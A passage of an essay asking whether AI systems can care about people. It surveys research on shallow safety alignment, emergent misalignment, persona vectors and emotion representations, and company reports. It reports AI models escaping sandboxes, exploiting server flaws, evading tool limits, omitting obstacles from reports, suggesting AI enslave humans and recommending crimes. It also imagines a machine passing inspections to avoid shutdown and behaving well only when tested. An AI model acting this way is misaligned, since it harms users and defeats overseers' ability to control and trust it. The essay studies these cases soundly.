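| Memorized | He gets a list of viaducts | He gets help with his résumé | Only the reply to the trained message changes |
| Shallow | He gets a list of viaducts | The model asks whether he is thinking of hurting himself | Replies to all messages with those words change |
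| General | The model asks whether he is safe | He gets help with his résumé | Replies to many kinds of danger change, including pills and gas leaks |

A model can also do the same thing in more than one of these ways. Researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model to do whatever a flawed scoring system was supposed to like, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient in a soup. Tracing this answer through the network, the researchers found a strong direct link from recipes to chocolate, which training had evidently created, and a weaker route through a general representation of the scoring system's tastes. Suppressing the general representation was still enough to change the answer to vegetables. This representation also led the model to do things it had not been trained to do. The model had read that the system liked poems with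 an extra verse about the poem itself, and it added such verses about 85 percent of the time.

### Telling moral reasoning from an imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, that it is possible to "perform well but not understand".

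In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model has stable moral commitments or only imitates the surface form of moral reasoning. The problem is severe for language models because they have been trained on most of the moral questions experts have devised, along with the experts' discussions of the answers. A model that answers a famous dilemma well could be repeating someone else's answer.

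The roadmap's first remedy is to write questions that no model has seen and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. This sounds like incest, so a model that matched it to the nearest familiar case might condemn it for reasons that don't apply.

The second remedy is to ask the same question in different words and formats. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap describes a case in which researchers got substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers when they asked a model for a brief reply in its own words instead of offering multiple choices. A model that memorized an answer in one format may well fail to give it in another.

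The third remedy is to vary the details of a case, including some that should change the verdict and some that shouldn't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. Testers can write many versions of one question with both kinds of change, then check whether the answers change when they should and otherwise stay the same. In the message about bridges, the reply should still include the question about self-harm if New York is replaced with Pittsburgh, but not if the lost job is replaced with a city survey.

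The roadmap also notes that moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key may be wrong for some of the people who use a model. It doesn't expect a clever test to solve this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Nora can also explain moral views she doesn't share, but when the man writes to her, she acts on her own view, while a model's conduct might depend on which view the conversation had brought up.

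A complete table of caring responses would pass all of these tests, but no trained network has room to store one, so the tests can still expose a network that answers from memory. Researchers have not usually evaluated models this way, however. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most checked only whether a model's verdicts on curated scenarios matched people's verdicts.

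### New cases and irrelevant details

Whoever writes a curated scenario has already decided which facts matter and left out nearly everything else. In a real conversation, a man who has lost his job and asks about bridges doesn't label the job loss as important. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which features of a situation are morally relevant. It scored models on how well they identified these features, weighed them and combined them into a judgment, using the work of ethicists as a standard.

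The six leading models generally did better than people without expertise on the usual kind of scenario. Several did worse than those people when the researchers wrote new scenarios and buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones. We should expect roughly this pattern if the models had memorized answers to familiar cases. But the new scenarios also contained more irrelevant features than the old ones, so the models could have done worse because they had trouble ignoring those features, not because they relied on familiar examples.

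*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from tests of eight models. The researchers made morally irrelevant changes to cases and compared the lists of moral features the models returned. The number of features on a list changed significantly, but their content stayed much the same. For example, a model might list "he has lost his job" and "he may be at risk" separately for one version of the man's message and combine them for another. If the lists had depended on surface cues, the changes should have altered their content.

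The two results are compatible, because a model that overlooks the same thing every time can produce lists that are stable but incomplete. Asking a model to list moral features also hints that there are some to find. The chatbots that sent the man a list of bridges might have put his job loss at the top if someone had asked them what was morally important about his message. Nora notices the job loss without being asked, and noticing things unprompted is a large part of caring about people.

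Failures on new cases are also hard to interpret. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "robustness strategy" for arguing that a system lacks an ability because its success doesn't carry over to other tasks that need the same ability. Their example is a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably suspects that he cheated or memorized answers to questions she reuses.

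A failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model receives the word as a few chunks and has no direct access to its letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make mistakes that look like recalling a stored answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two without noticing that it was Noah's ark, but we don't conclude that they can't reason.

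Some language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. These models have kept giving that answer even when the story said the mother had died. In the same way, a model that knows many stories about lost jobs might misread an unusual one, but that mistake would not prove that it never works out what people need.

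Tests of caring face two further difficulties. The first is deciding how new a case has to be. If testers only change the names in a dilemma that a model has seen, they may be testing its memory, but no rule fixes how much else they must change. The second is deciding which human features an ability requires. People feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and a theorist could either include this discomfort in the definition of belief or treat it as a human peculiarity. Likewise, a model that never lies awake worrying about anyone may not care, or it may care in a different way than people do.

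### Refusals that depend on their openings

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing a model before and after a particular kind of training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 such requests.

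The safety-trained models refused almost all the requests. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. Without safety training, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests and Gemma to 85.4 percent. When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" and let these versions continue, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. These versions had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore produce good results on the test by making such openings more likely and changing little else.

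To find out whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured how much training had changed the models' predictions at each position in a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities by adding up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next words, where *p* is a word's probability after training and *q* its probability before. Suppose only two words are possible. If training raises the first from 0.10 to 0.96 and lowers the second from 0.90 to 0.04, the divergence is 0.96 × ln 9.6 + 0.04 × ln 0.044, or about 2.05. If training raises the first only from 0.28 to 0.30, the divergence is about 0.001. In both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones, so training had mostly changed how the models began their replies.

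These models refused nearly everything on a varied list, so the tendency to refuse was fairly broad. If they had only stored an entry for each trained request, they would have refused those requests and behaved as before on all others. But the tendency's effect on the rest of the reply was shallow. Someone who cared about the people a request might hurt would be concerned about them throughout her answer. If Nora was halfway through telling a stranger something and realized he could use it to hurt his wife, she would stop.

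Qi and colleagues explain why training produces this result. People who write training examples rarely write a reply that starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Later in training, the model is scored on its own replies, but once it opens with a refusal almost every time, it hardly ever produces a bad beginning that the scoring could correct. When the researchers added examples that started badly and recovered, the effects of training extended further into the reply and the models withstood misuse better.

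How deep safety training goes depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, with a version that changes how the training is staged. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the words of 200 undesirable replies. The staged method's total effect was about three times as large in all three models. Between the 20th and 100th positions in a reply, where the effects of shallow training have usually faded, the average effect was 9.0 with the staged method, up from 3.3 with the standard one.

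A model can also register harm that its words don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in models' replies and examined the models' internal activity there. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished it from a harmless one. The activity at the words of the reply gave a much weaker signal.

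This resembles the mixed machine, whose reasoning part infers that the man is in danger while a stored reply goes out anyway. But the mixed machine's switch is permanent, whereas these models' knowledge of harm sometimes affects what they do. If the problem is a missing connection between that knowledge and their behavior, more training might supply it, and the training could build on knowledge that a lookup table lacks.

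### Bad code and bad character

Although safety training can change a model less than its designers hope, training on insecure code has changed one far more than intended. Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about their paper, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the trained model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this spread of misaligned behavior emergent misalignment.

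In a lookup table, this kind of training would have replaced the entries about code and left the others alone. A model relying on shallow cues would also have changed little outside code, since questions about philosophy share few words with requests for Python. The training must have changed something that affects the answers to both.

The controls suggest that the model had learned something about the purpose of the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not make the model malicious, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws were similar in both sets of insecure code, but the model became malicious only when the context offered no innocent reason for them.

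Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each area and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. One model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

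*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misalignment that follows bad training to erosion of a model's safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

Before it was trained on bad advice, this version showed no broad malice, but about 7 percent of its answers counted as misaligned. These fell into a few narrow areas and included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, so ordinary helpfulness was evidently not enough to protect a person in danger. However, OpenAI had also trained this version to comply with every request, and the failure might come from that training rather than from the lack of safety training.

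Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at any time. They ranked its 2.1 million patterns by how much more active each had become after the bad training, tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the original model's activity, and found the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective represented what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

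Other researchers have found ways to isolate traits without first looking for what bad training changed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to calculate a persona vector, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers start with a description of the trait, collect replies that show it and replies that don't, and subtract the average activity for the replies without the trait from the average for those with it. In a network with only two units, the averages might be (4, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for frank ones, so the vector for flattery would be (3, −1). Subtracting this vector from an activity of (5, 1) gives (2, 2), which should produce a franker reply. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a model for signs of flattery.

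In these experiments, changing one thing inside the model alters its conduct in many unrelated situations, which would not happen with the caring table. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models whose parameters are public. Strengthening single patterns inside well-behaved models raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent, and weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

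A pattern found in a model after it has gone wrong may describe the change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to address this by extracting the persona representation before any misaligned model exists and comparing its effects with those of matched random patterns. It argues that narrow bad training uses a representation the model already has. Reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest this. Wang and colleagues gave a model only a numerical reward for each answer, which contains much less information than a written example, and the model still became broadly misaligned. That would be easier to explain if the model already had a representation of bad characters and the reward only had to strengthen it.

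The experiments mainly concern misconduct, but they also provide evidence about good conduct. If GPT-4o had stored separate responses for people who were bored, short of money or frightened, training on insecure code would not have spoiled all of them, and each spoiled response would have had to be replaced individually. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples completely reversed the effects of the insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with ethics. This suggests that the good responses depended on something they shared, which the insecure code had suppressed but not destroyed.

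What a model's kind responses share may be a character more than a concern for anyone. If later training selects the assistant from the many people and characters that the model has learned to simulate, its kindness to the man could be general in the way a novelist's grasp of a kind character is general. It would extend to unplanned situations for as long as the model kept playing that character. People's characters also change through what they do, though usually more slowly than a model's. Nora's colleagues would be astonished if a month of careless record-keeping led her to recommend bank robbery, but less surprised if years of falsifying records made her callous.

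Emergent misalignment also has limits. The model trained on insecure code still gave acceptable answers to about four in five of the unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Questions about ethics and ambitions might not have revealed that change, because a model can still give decent answers about how to behave while behaving worse on its tasks.

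### Representations of harm and of emotion

Internal patterns that represent villains could explain why a model becomes cruel, but not what it does when someone needs help. Researchers have also looked for representations of harm and of feeling inside models that behave normally. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, patterns learned from ordinary text respond to particular kinds of harmful content. Later training as an assistant seems to have combined many of these into a more general pattern for harmful requests. The same training would have given a lookup table new refusals, but no representation of what the refused requests had in common.

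Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They asked the model to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics per emotion. To find the pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed variation that also appeared in unemotional text and checked when each pattern became active.

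The researchers also tested the patterns on twelve messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. One came from somebody who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The patterns measured immediately before the model began its reply generally matched the implied emotions, including desperation for this message. The "loving" pattern was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers take as a sign that the assistant tends to respond with empathy.

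Emotional words could have produced these matches, so Sofroniew and colleagues also used messages that were nearly identical except for a number. In these messages, a user says he has just taken a dose of Tylenol for his back pain, and the number of milligrams ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion patterns changed with the dose, whereas a shallow system that reacted to words such as "pain" would have treated the messages alike. The model may well have memorized which doses are dangerous, as people do, but it used that knowledge to interpret the situation, and the interpretation affected its representation of emotion.

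The researchers then asked whether the patterns influenced what the model preferred. They wrote 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. From its choices they calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374 and defrauding elderly people scored 583. Activities that more strongly activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that more strongly activated the pattern for "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

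To test whether the patterns affect the choices or only correlate with them, Sofroniew and colleagues added the patterns artificially while the model considered half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with another would win about 77 percent of their comparisons after a gain of 212 points, and about 15 percent after a loss of 303.

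These are stated choices, and a model that says it would rather not defraud anyone might still help a user do it. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion patterns affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail and games its tests of success. This is closer to evidence about conduct. They use "functional emotions" for expressions and behavior that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on internal representations of it. They say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

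*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) doubts that the resemblance goes far enough. It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's emotion patterns are consistent and discrete. A functionalist need not worry much about this, since Martians could have fear with a different signature. Its more serious objection to a claim about caring is that the patterns change what the model writes but do not reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation as an emotion does in an animal. When Nora becomes afraid for the man, she stops thinking about her shift, answers faster, and cares more about finding out whether he is safe than about anything else she had planned.

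### From detecting danger to caring about someone

On the functional account, caring about the man requires a lasting desire for his welfare. A representation of harm can have wide effects on a model's behavior without being such a desire. Suppose the man's message activates a model's pattern for harmful requests, and the model replies that it can't help with information about bridges. The model has detected the danger and changed its reply because of it, but it has treated him as a source of harmful requests, and he is still alone with no one to talk to. A person who cared about him would think that refusing to give him the list was the least important part of the reply.

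The "loving" pattern is a better candidate because it accompanies sympathetic replies as well as refusals. But it was also active for a user who wanted a book to read with a cup of tea on a rainy afternoon, so it might represent a warm manner that the assistant adopts with everybody. Kind people often have such a manner, but so do receptionists who are thinking about something else. To tell care from a warm manner, researchers would need to know whether the pattern gets stronger as the man's situation gets worse, and whether strengthening it makes the model find out more about him or only write more affectionately.

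Sofroniew and colleagues add that the emotion patterns don't by themselves track how any particular person feels. The patterns represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and the researchers found no evidence of a mood that persists in the model's activity. But the model can look back at its activity from earlier in the conversation, so it could follow the man's state that way. This is less like Nora's worry, which lasts all evening, and more like the concern of a nurse who can't form new memories and rereads her notes before every sentence. A functionalist could accept the notes as part of the nurse's concern, provided that what she reads in them changes what she does for her patient.

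*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models do not have it. But on the functional account, whether they lack concern is an empirical question. Researchers could look for a state that becomes active when the man seems to be in danger, however he expresses it. They could then weaken that state and see whether the question about self-harm, the suggestion of his sister and the attempt to find someone else all become less likely.

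If the man says that he photographs bridges, a state representing his danger should become much less active, while one representing sad messages about bridges would stay the same. If he then mentions that his daughter has stopped answering her phone, a model that cared about him would have a new reason to be concerned, for her sake and his, even though the conversation is no longer about bridges.

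## What the argument means for claims that an AI system is aligned

People who call an AI system aligned roughly mean that it does, or tries to do, what the people it serves want, and that it doesn't work against anyone's interests. They could be making any of three claims:

- The system behaved well when people tested it.
- The system would behave well in every situation.
- The system cares about the people its actions affect.

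Block's argument shows only that a system could behave well in every situation without caring. The caring table would do whatever Nora would do, and it cares about nobody. The argument gives no reason to doubt that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well everywhere. That is doubtful because nobody can test everything, just as a hospital can't be sure how a new nurse will always behave after three months' probation.

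A complete caring table would be exactly as safe as Nora, because it would answer anything typed to it as she would have. It would also have her faults, so a liar who could get a patient's address out of Nora could get it out of the table with the same lies. A hospital interested only in what happened to its patients would have no reason to prefer either.

The table might even be more robust to tampering. Rewriting a hundred of its entries would spoil only a hundred replies, whereas training GPT-4o on insecure code spoiled some of its answers on unrelated subjects. If a system's kindness has a single source, damage to that source can spoil all of it.

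Caring doesn't guarantee good behavior either. The obtuse friend who sends the man a list of bridges cares about him and may get him killed. But caring is one of the best reasons to expect good behavior in situations people can't foresee. Parents leave a child with her grandmother without going over every possible emergency because they expect the grandmother's love to lead her to do something sensible. If a company could establish that its model cared about people and understood them well enough, it would have a good reason to expect kindness in situations nobody had tested.

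### What a finite number of tests can show

Suppose a company knows that its model is kind in one of two ways. The model may have a general concern for people, a lasting desire for their welfare that works together with whatever it believes. Or it may have a patchwork of learned responses and rules of thumb, each covering some kinds of situation. Nobody can build a machine with room for a table of caring responses to every situation, so the patchwork has gaps. Before any testing, the company thinks the two equally likely.

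By Bayes' rule, the company should multiply its odds that the model has general concern rather than a patchwork, after each test, by the probability of the result if the model has general concern divided by the probability if it has a patchwork. On familiar tests, which resemble the model's training, the model is certain to pass in either case, so this ratio is 1 and even a thousand passes don't change the odds.

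Now suppose the company invents new kinds of test. General concern still guarantees a pass, but the patchwork covers each new kind only half the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds in favor of general concern by 1 ÷ ½, or 2. After ten passes the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the probability of general concern is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent.

| Results so far | Odds of general concern | Probability of general concern | Chance of passing the next new kind of test |
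|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 familiar passes | 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 pass on a new kind | 2 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 passes on new kinds | 32 to 1 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 10 passes on new kinds | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

After passing a thousand familiar tests, the model still has a one in four chance of failing the next new kind of test. But if the company hadn't been certain of the results in advance, a thousand passes in a row would have given it 95 percent confidence that the model fails fewer than 0.3 percent of tests drawn from the same source, which is useful to know about a model that will mostly do familiar tasks.

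The figure of 99.9 percent depends on several assumptions, some of which matter a lot. One is that a model with general concern never fails a test, although people who care make mistakes. If such a model passed 90 percent of new kinds of test, ten passes would still raise the probability of general concern to 99.7 percent. Nine passes and one failure would give about 97.5 percent, whereas under the original assumption a single failure would rule out general concern.

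The ten tests also have to differ from one another as well as from the training. If they are variants of one situation, a patchwork that covers one of them probably covers them all, so ten passes count as one and the probability reaches only 67 percent. Once a company trains a model on the tests it failed, those tests are no longer new, and passing them later is no evidence of general concern.

The most doubtful assumption is that there are only two possibilities, general concern and the patchwork. Suppose the company also allows a 1 percent chance that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, and splits the rest equally between the other two. Ten passes on new kinds of test nearly eliminate the patchwork. They raise the probability of general concern to about 97.9 percent, but they also raise the probability that the model behaves well only during tests from 1 percent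 to about 2 percent. Further passes can't separate these two possibilities, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass every test it recognizes.

### Two reasons to look inside

Researchers can also use evidence from inside a model in the same calculation. Suppose they weaken one internal state, and the model's replies about pills, gas leaks and bridges all get worse together. They might put the chance of this at 90 percent if the model has general concern and 10 percent if it has a patchwork. The odds that it has general concern then rise ninefold, slightly more than they would after three passes on new kinds of test.

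A model's internal processing can be evidence about how it would behave in situations that nobody has tested. An engineer X-rays a weld only because she can't test it under every load it will have to bear. A behaviorist about caring has as much reason as Block to look inside a model for this evidence.

Psychologism about caring is the view that the processing is part of what caring is. Someone who accepts it has another reason to look inside a model, even with a printout of everything the model would ever do. The calculation above labeled one possibility "general concern", but a model that only worked out what Nora would say, and said it, would have passed the same ten tests. The difference might not matter to a hospital, but it would matter to the man who wants to know whether the model is concerned for him.

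Predicting what a model will do also takes different evidence from showing that it cares. For prediction, any reliable sign is enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a pattern of activity that usually comes before a lie would be useful even if it played no part in the lying. To show caring, on the functional account, researchers would have to find a state that represents the man's welfare and directs what the model does for him. So a company that has found a good warning sign has not necessarily found its model's values, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the sign for that reason.

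### Behavior first or mechanism first

Philosophers disagree about how much weight internal evidence should have. Yetman cites several papers, including a 2024 paper by Alex Grzankowski, that generally conclude that representations are invaluable for explaining what language models do. Yetman also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder by whatever route is open. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, a single explanation covers every route, much as one desire explains all of Nora's suggestions for getting the man some company.

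Bonard agrees that reading a program can show whether it has values, as it did for Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, but doubts that this works for today's networks, which may have picked up goals in training that nobody gave them.

Bonard proposes starting with a theory of the capacities that an ability requires, choosing experiments that reveal those capacities in people, and running the same experiments on the AI. Humanlike results count as evidence that the AI has the ability. The tests have to rule out shortcuts like BERT's. A test for caring, for example, might include a message from someone who is in danger but sounds cheerful.

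The method needs a theory to start from, and Bonard, writing about communication, acknowledges that the result can be no more certain than the theory and the tests. This is a serious limitation when the method is applied to caring. A functionalist would test whether the model finds new ways to reach a goal when the old ones fail, but someone who thinks caring requires feeling would consider the result irrelevant.

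In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting an AI's mechanisms and behavior in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. The eventual aim is to log a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Nora's log while the man was typing might include "believes he may hurt himself" and "wants him not to be alone tonight". The mixed machine, which thinks for itself but takes its kind replies from a store, would have the belief in its log but not the desire. The caring table's log would be blank. Someone would still have to decide which internal states to log as wants.

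Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who look inside a network usually start in the wrong place, by listing what a belief or desire does and then searching for a state that does those things. They worry mainly that several different states may fit the list. For example, people sometimes accept a claim without believing it, as when a lawyer proceeds on the basis that her client is innocent. Acceptance guides action much as belief does, but it changes with the stakes, while belief follows the evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that present methods of reading a network's activity can tell the two apart, but researchers can do so by changing the stakes and observing how the system behaves.

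Similarly, a model might aim at the man's welfare because it is playing a helpful assistant, or because it wants him to be well. An internal state that steers its replies toward his safety is consistent with either. If the aim disappears when a user asks the model to stop being an assistant and just fix some code, it probably came from the role.

Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers learn what to look for by studying behavior. They give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and scientists at first studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. Scientists had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals come mostly from other fish and that prey produce small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

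For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment, and they suggest varying four things: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Evaluators could use these variations to design new kinds of test. For example, the man's message could arrive while the model is booking his flight to New York, after fifty messages about camera lenses, with a telephone line the model could use to call his sister.

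They allow that looking inside is worthwhile but deny that it is the largest part of the work, and they think scientists can answer many pressing questions about models without deciding whether models have mental states. This seems right for predicting behavior. But a complete lookup table of caring responses would pass however they varied the conversation, so their approach can't settle whether a system cares. The approach is also vulnerable to a system that behaves differently when it detects an observer, a problem they raise themselves. If the model recognizes every new context as another test, passing more of them doesn't show how it would behave unobserved.

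### Having no values and having hostile ones

A system that doesn't care about people isn't necessarily against them. The caring table has no aims, so it has none that conflict with anyone's. If a thousand of its entries went missing, the machine would give no answer in those situations, and someone who wrote to it in one of them might come to harm, but the table wouldn't notice or exploit the gap.

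The mixed machine is more dangerous because it can plan. Suppose the hospital has told it to keep as many beds free as possible. At two in the morning, an elderly widower is medically fit to leave, but the heating in his house is broken. Nora would let him sleep until breakfast. The machine's store of kind responses has no entry for this case, so nothing interrupts its reasoning, and it works out the best way to free the bed. It orders a taxi, prints the forms, and schedules his discharge for half an hour before the day doctor arrives, because that doctor tends to object. The machine has nothing against the widower, but his comfort isn't one of its goals.

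A better planner makes the gaps in the store worse, because the people who wrote it could provide only for courses of action they thought of, and a capable machine will find others. In the terms of the worked example, the more capable a system is, the more of its situations will be of new kinds.

A hostile system would look for the gaps and would have a reason to behave well while people were watching, which makes tests of it much less informative. A patchwork has no such reason. It does better on familiar tests because it learned them, and a fair sample of unfamiliar ones will expose it. But the mixed machine could come to resemble a hostile system without any hostility. If it inferred that the hospital would switch it off after a failed inspection, and that it could not free beds while switched off, passing inspections would become part of its plan for freeing beds. It would then be like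 Carl, who is attentive to his patient because he wants her money.

Some of the conduct that developers have reported looks more like indifference than malice. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier. In each category, the model went ahead despite an obstacle or a reason to stop. That could be the mixed machine's kind of failure, or it could be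 a mistake by a system that did not realize the restriction mattered to anyone. A description of the actions isn't enough to tell which.

The distinction also affects the remedy. If a system lacks concern in some situations, its makers can try to extend its concern to those situations, and the system has no reason to resist. If it has aims that conflict with theirs, it may resist correction or pretend to accept it.

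### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer as evidence

Both companies mostly make claims about harm and behavior, which do not require showing that a model cares about anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) organizes its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment that pervades a model's behavior is very unlikely. Separate claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is how gaps in a patchwork would look from outside, and the safeguards that should limit the damage.

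Anthropic gives four grounds for believing that it has not missed any pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training that the current models received, and its assessment of their alignment. Only the last is about how the current models behave. Relying on earlier models is sensible as long as the current ones resemble them. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their dispositions might change suddenly as they grow.

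In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, keeps the rating at low.

The most recent results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping.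 Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement, and a model that had merely grown more capable would presumably have escaped more often. How much we can infer from it about other situations depends on how it came about. The 1,800 scenarios are much better evidence if training taught the model to respect limits in general than if it taught the model only to stay inside sandboxes. In the second case, they are familiar tests and may be weak evidence of what the model would do with a sensitive form on a government website. An agent that met 1,000 situations like those tested, in the same proportions, would still leave the sandbox about 30 times.

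OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) states that while the company is still training and testing a model, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of containment, and requires evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Containment would protect people whether the model was a lookup table, a mixed machine or a hostile planner, as long as it held. OpenAI adds that sandboxes alone are not enough, citing a July incident in which its agents broke out of one and attacked the company Hugging Face.

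The behavioral tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover whether the model obeys warnings and restrictions, leaves a planted weakness alone, and is honest with users about its code or a broken search tool. OpenAI also simulated its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehavior. These simulations make testing more like real use, though mostly for the kinds of work that employees already do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra had similar results on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

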